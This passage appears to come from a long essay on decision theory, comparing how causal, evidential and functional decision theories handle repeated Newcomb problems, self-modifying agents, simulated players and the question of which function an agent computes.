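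Casper's example was a CDT agent that meets a mind reader with zero tolerance for CDT and saves itself by switching to EDT. The commenter agreed that this works if the mind reader looks directly at the code. If the mind reader relies on past behaviour, the agent still has a long history of acting like a CDT agent. Then one of two things could happen:

- The predictor classifies it as a CDT agent and kills it, although it has already switched.
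- The predictor recognises it as an agent that rewrites itself under pressure, correctly infers that it has switched to EDT, and spares it.

An agent that survives in the second way, by rewriting itself, can be exploited by a predictor that knows it will do so. The predictor might only pretend to kill agents that don't use EDT, wait for the agent to switch, and then extort money with a scheme that works on EDT agents, such as XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, the victim gets a letter demanding payment only if either a disaster has happened or the victim will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the disaster hasn't happened, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent the disaster.

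The same commenter uses Parfit's hitchhiker problem to describe a disadvantage of being hard to predict. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay after they reach safety. A CDT agent won't pay once it is safe, so a driver who can predict this leaves it there. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets a lift.

Suppose some predictors strand people on purpose and then demand 10% of their income every year for a rescue. They have nothing to gain from stranding a CDT agent, which will never pay. An FDT agent that knows about these predictors could refuse to pay whenever it thinks someone engineered the situation, but that encourages them to hide what they are doing. It might instead try to look like a CDT agent, but honest rescuers use the same evidence. If the agent hides its willingness to pay from the extortionists, it also hides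 it from honest rescuers, and may die in the desert after an ordinary accident.

Casper accepted the commenter's point about past behaviour. He said he had been thinking of predictors whose methods work on the agents they usually meet but fail on an agent designed to defeat them. An agent can defeat such a predictor by rewriting itself, but only once or until the predictor learns that it does this. After that, the predictor can use the agent's habit of rewriting itself to forecast what it will do.

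Self-modification can also make an agent easier to predict. The commenter notes that an agent could install a component that destroys the agent if it breaks a promise or tampers with the component. Anyone who could inspect that code would have good reason to trust the promise.

### When a different choice means different code

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, connects an agent's choices with its code in another way. She imagines a robot that learns its source code is "A". It can do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs a simulation of A on the same observations and finds, as expected, that A outputs X. When it chose X, though, it thought it could have done Y.

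If the robot holds its code fixed, then to consider doing Y it has to reason about a counterpossible, an impossible world where A outputs Y. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, and the more computing power the robot has, the sooner it will find the contradiction in this world. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* calls the need to model such worlds a big challenge for FDT. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, asks why considering another action should mean supposing something mathematically false about a fixed function.

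Taylor proposes letting the code vary with the policy. If the robot had done Y after seeing those observations, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different, perhaps "B", and it would never have seen that its code was A. The imagined world is consistent, because in that world B outputs Y. The robot can therefore learn something about which code it has from its choice of policy. Taylor accepts that this has implications for the past, because if the code is B, the programmers wrote B, and something must have led them to write it.

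Taylor compares this to Omega making different predictions for different policies. Consider a player who has taken one box in 100 games and now thinks of taking both. Taylor says the player should imagine that its code was always going to take both boxes in game 101. Someone who read the code before the first game would have predicted this, but a predictor that has only the record would not, because code that keeps taking one box would have produced the same 100 choices. On this view, a player that changes strategy is learning something about the code it already had, and whether the change spoils the forecast depends on whether the predictor could have learned it first.

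The proposal has its own problem, which Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, illustrated with a repeated choice. Going left always pays $10 and going right pays $5. An agent has learned this over many rounds, and its code goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite everything it has seen. The most likely world containing such code might be very different from the real one, and going right might pay $100 there. The agent could then go right because of a payoff that has nothing to do with its actual situation.

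Taylor replied that holding the code fixed is at least as strange, since the agent then has to imagine a program built to maximise its payoff picking the worse option, and that it is more plausible that an agent going right isn't running such a program. Demski answered with a more detailed case, in which the code has a built-in exception that makes it go right if, after at least ten rounds, it has gone right at most a tenth of the time. If some of the worlds with code like this have extremely high payoffs, the agent may keep going right in order to be the agent in one of them. It would then never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted to "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, and came to find the approach more plausible, but still expected it to run into this problem.

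Taylor also concedes that her proposal doesn't determine which alternative code the agent should imagine. Another commenter suggested the smallest possible change, a program identical to A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way to carry out her idea, though she had noted elsewhere that adding special cases to code can be a bad way to do it. She has since said that policy-dependent source code works less well than she first thought. When she proposed it, she already expected it to have a lot in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy.

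## The causal and evidential views: reputation and evidence instead of a special dependence

Taylor's proposal is close to EDT, and many critics of logical decision theory think that EDT or CDT is enough. On their view, a choice can cause later forecasts and be evidence about earlier ones, and no third kind of dependence matters. This view fits repeated encounters well, because a choice made too late to affect today's forecast may still affect tomorrow's.

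### One-boxing as an investment

If a CDT agent will meet a record-based predictor again, the agent's current choice can change what is in the next opaque box. The agent then has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, because doing so builds a reputation for one-boxing.

The simplest case is the predictor that copies the agent's previous choice. Taking one box today costs the agent the $1,000 in the transparent box and puts $1,000,000 in tomorrow's opaque box. If w is the weight the agent gives to the next game's money compared with today's, one-boxing pays when

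w × 1,000,000 > 1,000, which means w > 0.001

The weight can reflect impatience, or doubt about whether there will be another game. A patient agent that is 99% sure the current game is the last has a weight of 0.01, so it still takes one box. It takes both only when it is more than 99.9% sure.

Suppose there are exactly ten games and the predictor starts by expecting one-boxing. A CDT agent that knows all this takes one box in the first nine games and both boxes in the tenth, for a total of $10,001,000. A steady one-boxer gets $10,000,000 and a steady two-boxer gets $1,010,000. The CDT agent makes the tenth forecast wrong, but this earns it only $1,000 more than steady one-boxing.

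A similar pattern occurs in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although they would both do better if both cooperated. When two calculating players repeat this game a known number of times, the last round can undo their cooperation. Both will defect in that round, so neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and so on back to the first. This backward reasoning doesn't apply to the copying predictor, which has no interests of its own and will fill the tenth box for anyone who took one box in the ninth game.

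In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri starts from David Lewis's finding that Newcomb's problem can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma in which taking one box corresponds to cooperating. He argues that because the game is symmetric, two players who both maximise their payoffs will behave alike, so the forecast should match the choice even if the predictor has no supernatural powers. But this treats the predictor as a second player with its own payoffs, which it doesn't have in the usual story.

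The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues on his blog that a repeated game for total payoff isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is no longer best against every possible opponent. In his example, if the other player uses tit-for-tat, copying one's previous move, then cooperating until the next-to-last round earns $1,005, while always defecting earns $510. Likewise, taking both boxes is no longer always best in a series of Newcomb games, so a CDT agent that takes one box there is still following its theory.

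This is why Neal excludes future episodes from the problem. He notes that the philosopher J. L. Mackie considered repeated play but thought it was not in the spirit of the problem. Other philosophers have studied the repeated game in its own right. Roy Sorensen published a paper on iterated versions of Newcomb's problem in *Synthese* in 1985. Wolfgang Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, argues that a strategy should make future actions depend on future decision situations, so an agent has to rank the situations it might end up in. He also applies this to the iterated Newcomb's problem. Against the copying predictor, for example, an agent would rather start tomorrow with a full box than an empty one, whatever it then does.

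How often an agent must take one box to keep a good reputation depends on the predictor's rule. Heighn's Omega fills the opaque box if the player took one box in more than half of the earlier games. A player who did so in 60 games out of 100 can take both boxes in each of the next 19 games and find a million dollars every time, because 60 out of 119 is still more than half. A CDT agent that knows the rule will do this, and then take one box just often enough to stay above half.

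A reputation is worth nothing against a predictor that ignores the agent's record and rereads its program before every game. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's forecast, so a CDT agent takes both boxes every time, even in an endless series, and gets $1,000 a game. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an action in classical game theory can affect only an agent's future reputation, but under FDT, the action an agent is planning can affect its reputation now if others can partly see how it decides.

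### What the agent already knows about its record

An EDT agent asks what its choice would be evidence for, and that depends on what it already knows. A known fact "screens off" the choice from the forecast if, given that fact, the choice provides no further information about the forecast. For an agent's record, this means

P(box full | one-boxing, record) = P(box full | two-boxing, record)

Suppose an EDT agent remembers taking both boxes in the previous game and knows that the predictor copies its previous choice. It can be certain that the opaque box is empty, so taking one box now wouldn't be evidence that the box is full. If this is the final game, it takes both boxes. In earlier games it takes one, because that is evidence that the opaque box will be full in the next game. It therefore plays the ten games exactly as a CDT agent does.

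Suppose instead that an EDT agent has forgotten whether it took one box or both in the previous game. It thinks the two equally likely, and it knows that it repeats its previous choice 80% of the time. If it takes one box in the final game, the probability that it also did so in the previous game, and that the box is therefore full, is 0.8. If it takes both, that probability is 0.2. Its expected payoffs are $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for both, so it takes one. A CDT agent with the same memory loss takes both, because its choice now can't change what it did in the previous game.

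A known record is also not enough if the agent isn't sure that the predictor used only the record. Let m be the probability that the predictor has a perfect model of the agent instead. The part of the forecast that comes from the record is the same whatever the agent does, so one-boxing is better news by

m × 1,000,000 − 1,000

In the last game, an EDT agent that remembers everything therefore still takes one box if it thinks the chance that it faces such a predictor is more than one in a thousand. It would be hard to put the chance lower than that after a long series of correct forecasts of erratic play, like those of Leslie's Professor Laplace.

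Neal works out the same distinctions for predictors that sort people into categories. Players who know the categories, which one they are in and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it learn nothing about the box from their own choice. Players who don't know their category do learn something from it, and their confidence that the forecast is right should equal the predictor's overall accuracy. Players who know their category but have no idea how people in it usually choose are an intermediate case. Their own choice is a sample of one from that category. With two equally common categories and a predictor that is 70% accurate, such a player should be exactly 70% confident in the forecast. If 80% of people are in one category and 20% in the other, that confidence should be about 72% for someone in the larger category and 63% for someone in the smaller.

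Players also know things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. Neal imagines a player who thinks of a clever and unusual argument for taking both boxes, and so doubts that a predictor who sorts people into categories could have foreseen it. A player who has just found a new reason to change strategy is in much the same position. Such doubts can make the choice weaker evidence about the forecast, though Neal adds that the predictor could use narrow categories in which an apparently unusual trait is common.

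A player's own strategy can also screen off its choice. In another of Neal's examples, half of all players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee the random outcomes, so it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who has settled on 0.8 knows before acting that the box is full, so the outcome of the randomising gives them no further evidence about it.

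Some philosophers think that enough self-knowledge would make EDT agree with CDT in general. In the smoking lesion problem, they say, a smoker first notices a craving, or "tickle". The craving is already evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. *metatickles and ratificationism* discusses Ellery Eells's version of this argument, in which EDT gives correct advice to anyone who appropriately monitors their own deliberation, for instance by knowing their beliefs and desires. Neal objects that this requires all the players to be perfectly rational, in which case they would all make the same choice and predicting them would be trivial. If some players make mistakes, a player's choice can still reveal which decision rule they use, which their beliefs and desires didn't reveal.

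### The case for two boxes against a statistical predictor

Neal accepts that a choice can be evidence about the forecast but denies that this is a reason to take one box. He tries to persuade one-boxers in stages, starting with the smoking lesion problem, where nearly everyone agrees one should smoke.

Neal first changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and everyone has the same beliefs about smoking. The lesion now makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule that prescribes smoking. They can't tell beforehand from a craving whether they have the lesion, so deciding to smoke really is bad news, and EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks one should still smoke, because abstaining has no effect on the lesion.

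Next he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. Suppose the players are adults in Toronto, and they know that either 80% of Torontonians take one box or only 20% do. If the majority takes one box, the predictor fills everybody's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. A player who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and who sees herself as typical, should reason that if she takes one box, the probability that most people do is

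(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So EDT seems to recommend taking one box here too. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. A common argument for taking one box is that one-boxers end up richer, which is false in this game.

Finally, Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and diet. A predictor achieves 80% accuracy using some of this information, perhaps library records or restaurant orders. A great many common causes may link a player's choice to other people's earlier choices. Neal argues that if the player knew exactly which causes these were, taking both boxes would clearly be right, so it must also be right when the player doesn't know. He thinks people take one box partly because there are too many possible causes to picture clearly.

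The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument with a gene that predicts what people will do. A test would tell the player which variant they have, and so whether the box is full. Pollock claims that the player should take both boxes after either result, so there is no point in paying $500 for the test. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the player faces different problems before and after the test. A choice is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so different choices can be rational before and after it. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

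The impersonal problem doesn't settle this, because it removes the fact that one-boxers appeal to, which is that they end up richer on average in the ordinary problem. Neal has to explain this fact by saying that one-boxers tend to belong to categories the predictor favours. CDT has a better explanation when the predictor uses a player's own past choices. A habitual two-boxer finds the box empty because he took both boxes in earlier rounds. He should have taken one box then, because that would have led the predictor to fill later boxes.

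### When the predictor simulates the player

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about a predictor that simulates the player's thoughts in detail. He assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which such a simulation would be conscious. Someone deciding which boxes to take therefore can't tell whether they are the real player or the simulation.

If they are the simulation, taking one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If they are the real player, taking one box costs $1,000. With each equally likely, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

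1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,500

So CDT itself recommends one-boxing, without any logical kind of dependence, because the simulated choice causes the box to be filled. This result doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, whereas EDT's advantage for one-boxing is $999,000 multiplied by that accuracy. With a nearly perfect simulation, EDT's advantage is about twice the CDT figure, because two deliberators each make a choice worth $499,500.

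The argument depends on the simulated player caring about the real one. A simulated player who didn't care would choose as if real, and CDT would recommend both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure which it is. He acknowledges that some people may not count this as Newcomb's problem, because the player no longer knows that the boxes have already been filled.

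Neal considers only a single game, but the argument extends to a series. A simulation of the tenth game would have to include the player's memories of the first nine, so the simulated player would also know that this was the last game. A CDT agent that took seriously the possibility that it was the simulated player would take one box even in the last game. A new strategy based on those memories wouldn't help it escape the prediction, because the simulation would adopt the strategy too.

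It is less clear what CDT implies when a predictor reasons about the player without creating a conscious copy. A person can work out what a short program will do with pencil and paper, and presumably this creates no conscious being that could wonder whether it is real. Neal sets artificial players aside. A digital computer would be easy to duplicate exactly, but he doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

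Neal also finds that a player may do best by choosing at random if the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several of them to improve its forecast. In a simple example that is not from his paper, the predictor runs 101 simulations, each of which randomises independently, and goes with the majority. If the player takes one box with probability 0.75, a majority of the simulations will almost certainly do so too, and the opaque box will be full. A quarter of the time, the real player will take both boxes and gain an extra $1,000, which adds about $250 a game on average. This strategy fails if the predictor can also foresee the outcome of the real player's randomising.

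### The effect of a decision theory on the forecast

Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute takes another causal approach in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He argues that authors often claim one decision theory performs better than another without saying what performing well means. He measures a theory's performance by the average payoff if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow it, perhaps through education.

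In his model of Newcomb's problem, an agent's decision theory can affect the forecast through an ordinary causal path. The theory might influence the agent's eye movements, body language or brain activity, for example, and the predictor might observe these. The act itself has no effect on the forecast. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. The average payoff under a theory is then

x × P(agent takes both boxes) + z × P(predictor forecasts one-boxing)

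CDT agents always take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when agents follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT gains x and loses z × Δ, so it performs better when

Δ < x / z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If an agent's decision theory fully determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and EDT does far better. If it has no effect, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. A randomising theory can do better than either if the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises slowly at first, and then faster, as agents become more likely to take both boxes.

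An EDT agent, however, decides by how strongly forecasts and choices are correlated, not by Δ. It therefore takes one box against the eye-colour predictor if it doesn't know the predictor's method. But Δ is 0 there, so teaching someone EDT would cost them $1,000.

Sjölander leaves repeated decisions to future research, but his measure suggests that whether a player can escape a forecast depends on when the player's strategy changes. Suppose a predictor goes by the majority of a player's previous choices, and someone turns a steady one-boxer into a steady two-boxer. Making this change just before game 101 has no effect on the forecast for that game, but making it before game 1 reverses that forecast. A player can therefore escape a record-based forecast by changing strategy late, even though the player's original strategy caused the forecast.

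A policymaker can use this measure to decide which theory to teach, but it doesn't settle what an agent should choose. Even when Δ is 1, a CDT agent in Sjölander's model takes both boxes, because its act still has no effect on the forecast. Like Casper's account of choosing source code, the model offers little guidance to an agent that already has a decision theory.

### FDT's reply

Defenders of FDT object that CDT's calculation leaves out a correlation that the agent knows to be reliable. Suppose a CDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor is undecided and thinks there is a 50% chance that the box is full. It uses that 50% for both options, so it values taking both boxes at $501,000 and taking one at $500,000. Once it decides to take both, it has to conclude that the box is probably empty, and its expected payoff falls to $11,000. The $501,000 figure would be right if the predictor did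 no better than chance, but the agent never believed that.

CDT's defenders usually answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can compare the predictor to a being like Alpha, who rewards agents for choosing alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison is weak, because Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision it expects. An agent might reasonably complain that it has no say in which decision procedure it uses, but it can hardly say the same of its decision. They argue that the problem therefore punishes two-boxers, not rational agents as such. They add that calling one-boxing irrational begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether it is rational.

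This answers the charge of unfairness, but it doesn't show that an agent should respect every reliable correlation. FDT agents ignore some, as in the smoking lesion and eye-colour examples. FDT therefore needs a way to distinguish correlations that come from the agent's decision function from those that don't, and that requires a fact about which function the agent is computing.

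## The sceptical view: there may be no fact about which function an agent runs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process computes until somebody interprets the process. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor ran the player's algorithm or only something similar, or about whether an agent that has changed its strategy is still running the algorithm it ran before.

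### Two calculators and a minus sign

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. The foreign one is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one wouldn't and omits it wherever the ordinary one would, so it shows −4 for 2 + 2.

If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and displays its negative, which is a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside either machine determines which reading is correct. MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes, and that the algorithm each one runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs.

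There may likewise be no fact about which algorithm a predictor's simulation ran. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation is interpreted as running the player's algorithm, and both boxes if it is interpreted as running a different one. FDT would then make no definite recommendation even in the case that seems to suit it best.

Most accounts of physical computation require some mapping from physical states to computational ones. MacAskill objects that there are too many such mappings. Under one of them, part of the US economy might match the player's algorithm. A player who imagined the algorithm giving a different output would then also have to imagine a different economy, which could change the value of the outcome for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

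It is easy to find a mapping that fits what a process did once, but much harder to specify one in advance that holds through a hundred varied games. The economy example therefore seems weaker against a predictor with a long record than against a single simulation, although a long record doesn't show which of several well-fitting descriptions is the true one.

### From statistics to modelling

Even if there were a fact about which algorithm an agent runs, MacAskill thinks FDT would distinguish dependence from correlation in an odd way. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might paint the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favourite colour, and expect the player to take it. These predictions correlate with the player's choice but don't depend on the player's algorithm, and MacAskill thinks most ways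 of predicting people are like this. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

Casper responded by widening the definition of dependence. Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's draft, thought that FDT could accept two-boxing against such weak predictors, but also that nationality might not be a pure correlation. Suppose a Scottish player takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If the player chose differently, perhaps the other readers would too. The statistics about Scots would then change a little, though maybe not enough to change the forecast.

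MacAskill also describes a physical process, S, that makes people likely to take one box and separately causes money to be in the opaque box. An agent following FDT treats this as a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking lesion case, and takes both boxes. Suppose instead that S affects the money only through another agent, who inspects S and fills the box if S will make the player take one box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because somebody is making a prediction. But one could gradually make this second agent less sophisticated, until it had no idea what it was doing, or make S more like an agent. At some point during either change, a tiny physical difference would reverse what FDT recommends.

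Heighn replies that FDT's recommendation depends on whether two systems compute the same function, not on whether an agent is involved. Someone who merely inspects S isn't computing the player's function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes with or without the inspector. Other defenders point out that sudden switches are common in decision-making. For example, a traveller choosing between two hotels may switch when one price rises by a penny.

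The hotel comparison is only partly convincing, because the two hotels are about equally good at the point where the traveller switches. But if dependence is all or nothing, the estimated value of one-boxing could jump by nearly a million dollars at the point where FDT's advice changes. The player could smooth out the jump by assigning a probability to the predictor computing the player's function. However, this requires a fact about whether the predictor is computing that function, and MacAskill's calculator example is meant to show that there may be no such fact.

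### What else changes when one output changes

Wolfgang Schwarz's criticism concerns what an agent should imagine once it has identified its function. Philosophers can explain reasonably well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that a claim about what a function outputs isn't limited to any time or place, and he knows of no good model for supposing such a general claim, even when the claim could be true.

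He gives an abstract example in which FDT outputs B for problem P and B′ for a different problem P′. An agent facing P imagines that FDT outputs A instead. If the agent can't hold fixed that FDT still outputs B′ for P′, FDT may sometimes recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

An agent that remembers earlier games faced a different problem in each of them. Suppose it has taken one box 100 times and is now considering taking both. When it imagines taking both, it could hold its earlier choices fixed, which leaves its record unchanged, or let them vary, in which case it may have to imagine a record full of two-boxing. The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't determine which it should do.

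The same difficulty arises in Schwarz's example about having children. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, so, according to Schwarz, FDT tells him to have them. Heighn assigns values to the outcomes: $1,000,000 for a childless life, $100,000 for a life with children and nothing for not existing. If the father's choice matches the son's with probability 0.99, the expected values are

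having children: 0.99 × 100,000 = $99,000

not having children: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Heighn accepts the recommendation but argues that the comparison with CDT is unfair unless the father follows the same decision procedure as the son, whichever theory that is. A reader objected that the son already exists. Another problem is that a father and son who both follow FDT can still have different beliefs and memories, in which case the 0.99 needs some other justification.

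Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in the present problem. This is an ordinary possibility, so the agent doesn't have to imagine a false piece of mathematics. But an agent in its 101st game belongs to many kinds. It has to imagine a different record if it supposes that it is the kind that always takes both boxes, but it can keep the record it remembers if it supposes that it is the kind that takes both after 100 full boxes.

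### Whether the function or the output comes first

A commenter on Heighn's post about the 100 earlier games thought that subjunctive dependence gets the order of explanation backwards. On this view, what a physical system does determines which function describes it, rather than the function determining what the system does.

Heighn answered that a brain implements a decision procedure that determines what the body does. For example, when someone decides to raise their left hand, the hand goes up. The commenter agreed that a physical computation in the brain raises the hand, but argued that getting from that computation to a mathematical function requires adding facts about what the brain would have done with inputs it never received. The function summarises these facts, so it can't explain them.

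The commenter made a partial exception for things people build to a specification. If a programmer writes code to square numbers, the squaring function in a loose sense explains why the program prints 49 when someone enters 7. But human brains evolved without anyone first choosing a function for them to implement. A program that learns is somewhere in between, because someone may have written its learning rule to a specification, but what it does in game 101 also depends on what happened in the first 100 games.

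This objection doesn't make anyone less predictable, because a forecaster can use a summary of someone's behaviour whether or not the summary explains that behaviour. But it does challenge how FDT agents reason, since they reason as though setting the output of one function settles both the forecast and the act.

### Two descriptions of a learner

Suppose a calculator adds a number stored in its memory to whatever sum someone types. On Monday the memory holds 0, and the calculator shows 5 for 2 + 3. On Tuesday the memory holds 1, and it shows 6. The calculator computes the same function of the typed and stored numbers on both days, but a different function of the typed numbers alone.

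An agent that learns can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a player starts with a count of zero and adds one whenever it finds the opaque box full. It takes one box until the count reaches 100 and both boxes from then on. It finds the box full in each of the first 100 games, so it takes both in game 101.

One can describe this player as following the function "take both boxes if the history contains at least 100 full boxes, and otherwise take one", where the history is everything the player has seen so far. This description fits the player in every game, so it still shares a function with all its past selves. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, all 101 choices depend on that function.

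One can also describe the player as a rule for the present game, with only the current offer as input. The player one-boxes when given the offer in game 1 and two-boxes when given the same offer in game 101. A function can't have two outputs for one input, so under this description the player in game 101 runs a different function than its past selves did.

Both descriptions are accurate and predict every choice correctly. The first treats the count as an input to the agent, while the second treats it as part of the agent. MacAskill's calculators raise a question about how to read a symbol, but even if everyone agrees on what the symbols mean, the question of where the agent ends and its input begins remains.

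An agent can change internally without changing its rule for the present game. If the player's threshold were 1,000, its count would still rise to 100, but it would take one box in game 101, as it did in game 1. The old and new rules can also match for some offers and differ for others. After 100 games, a player might take both boxes only when the transparent one holds more than $500, and it would still treat smaller sums as it did in game 1.

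Yudkowsky and Soares's formula supports the whole-history description, because the agent's observations and beliefs are inputs to FDT. An agent can therefore learn and still compute FDT, but learning changes the input from game to game, so the outputs may differ. Under the present-game description the input repeats, but the agent stops running the same function once it responds to that input differently.

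The choice between descriptions would matter less if Schwarz's question had an answer. If the player can imagine a different output for its present history while holding its outputs for earlier histories fixed, its record stays the same under either description. Even if the player shares a function with its past selves, it then has no reason to imagine that they chose differently.

### Replies in defence of FDT

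Yudkowsky and Soares are neutral about whether functions exist as objects, but this doesn't answer the sceptics, who can still ask whether two machines compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares's more relevant reply is that the theory can leave open how an agent identifies what depends on its decision, provided that the agent imagines changes in all of those things and nothing else. They add that people can often tell when others are predicting them and can think through how their own behaviour might affect the prediction, so workable methods must exist.

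Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of a method for finding these dependencies as an open problem. MacAskill calls the theory "a promissory note" and thinks the problem is more serious, because without an account of the dependencies the theory has no definite implications even in its main examples.

Demski thinks CDT has a similar problem because it takes a causal structure as given. He suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than that the two are causally separate. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has a compelling account of how to learn causal structure from evidence, so CDT has the kind of method FDT lacks.

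Demski also compares these dependencies to a Bayesian's probabilities, which are subjective too, but he concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse. He thinks he needs facts about computation anyway, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on what computations happen in it. This reply won't persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind. He agrees with MacAskill that a satisfactory account must not have consequences like the one about the US economy, and says that avoiding them is one of the main obstacles.

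In his defence of FDT, Heighn responds to the calculator example. He notes that FDT is about functions, not algorithms. Quicksort and counting sort, for example, are different algorithms that compute the same function, since both put a list in order. He argues that what a calculator computes can't depend on how people read its display, because different people may read it differently. One calculator maps 2 + 2 to 4 and the other maps it to −4, so they compute different functions. The foreign calculator still has to work out the ordinary sum before it changes the sign, so both depend on addition as a "subfunction".

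A reader asked why we shouldn't instead say that the ordinary calculator computes the foreign answer and then drops the minus sign. Heighn appealed to MacAskill's setup of the example, but a description of the displays alone doesn't rule out the reader's version. We would have to look at the circuits, and even then a sceptic could ask how to interpret them.

Another defender of FDT proposed a test that doesn't require choosing between these readings. Under this test, two systems are linked in the way that matters if learning one's output helps someone work out the other's. In the defender's example, a player in a red room faces a twin in a blue room. The twin's program is written in a language identical to the player's except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The player assumes that its own program cooperates, then swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the steps of that computation.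 The result is still a valid computation, so the twin's program cooperates too.

This test can separate differences in input that matter from those that don't. If the learner had played its earlier games in a red room and were now in a blue one, the same swap would work, because its program never uses the colour. Swapping "no full boxes so far" with "100 full boxes so far" wouldn't work, because the program compares the count with 100. The swap would work for most pairs of earlier games, such as the 10th and the 20th, since the learner takes one box in both. Someone who knows the program can therefore get a definite answer for each pair of games.

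### Pragmatic FDT

A proposal from July 2026, "pragmatic FDT", gives up on defining when two algorithms are really the same. It counts them as equivalent only if someone can build the equivalence, by finding a translation between their inputs and outputs. If f is the agent's decision process, g is the other process and φ is the translation, the requirement is

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

This means one can translate g's input into f's terms, run f, translate the result back, and get what g would have produced. For MacAskill's calculators, the translation leaves the inputs alone and adds a minus sign to the outputs or removes one. The calculators are equivalent in this sense whatever the sign means. The translation can also be partial. For example, two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a low offer.

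The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing that.
2. It searches for probable equivalences between its own decision process and other processes in the world.
3. For each one, it finds the best rule to follow, assuming that the other process follows a matching rule. It weights the result by the probability that the equivalence is real, and uses the CDT assumptions for the remaining probability.
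4. It adopts the best of these rules if that beats the CDT option, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem expects that if it takes both boxes, the opaque one will be empty and it will get $1,000. It thinks that with probability p the predictor's simulation matches its own decision process, and that otherwise the opaque box is empty. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, so the agent does so if p is above 0.001. If the predictor looks only at a gene, the agent can't build or test a translation between its decision and the gene, so it takes both boxes. It can also ignore the US economy, since nobody has found an equivalence between the economy and the agent's decision process that an agent could use.

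The proposal accepts that advice can change suddenly as a predictor becomes more sophisticated. This happens when an equivalence the agent can benefit from appears or disappears, and a small difference between predictors may be enough to create such an equivalence.

The first step works for the player that counts full boxes, because CDT recommends taking both boxes if the player knows that game 101 is its last. The second step also works if the predictor runs a copy of the player's program with all its memories. The copy has the same count as the player, so the two stay equivalent even as the player learns.

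Finding an equivalence between the player and its past selves is harder. The proposal's test for uncertain cases is to give both processes a wide range of inputs and try to make them diverge. One could restore one copy of the player to its state in game 1 and another to its state in game 101, then make both the same offer. The first copy would take one box and the second would take both, so the equivalence fails for that offer. If the threshold were 1,000, the copies would agree.

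One could object that a translation can relabel outputs too. It could pair "both boxes" in game 101 with "one box" in game 1, and the two selves would then match. A translation that covers only one choice can make almost any two processes match, which brings back MacAskill's worry about too many mappings. Testing more offers would rule out many such translations, but the proposal has no fixed rule for how many tests are enough, only ordinary scientific judgement.

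Testing can also change a player that learns. If the player counts the test games, the tests change its state. A tester can avoid this with a program by restarting it from a saved copy before each test, but a person can't return to how they were 100 games ago and has to judge from memory how they would have responded then.

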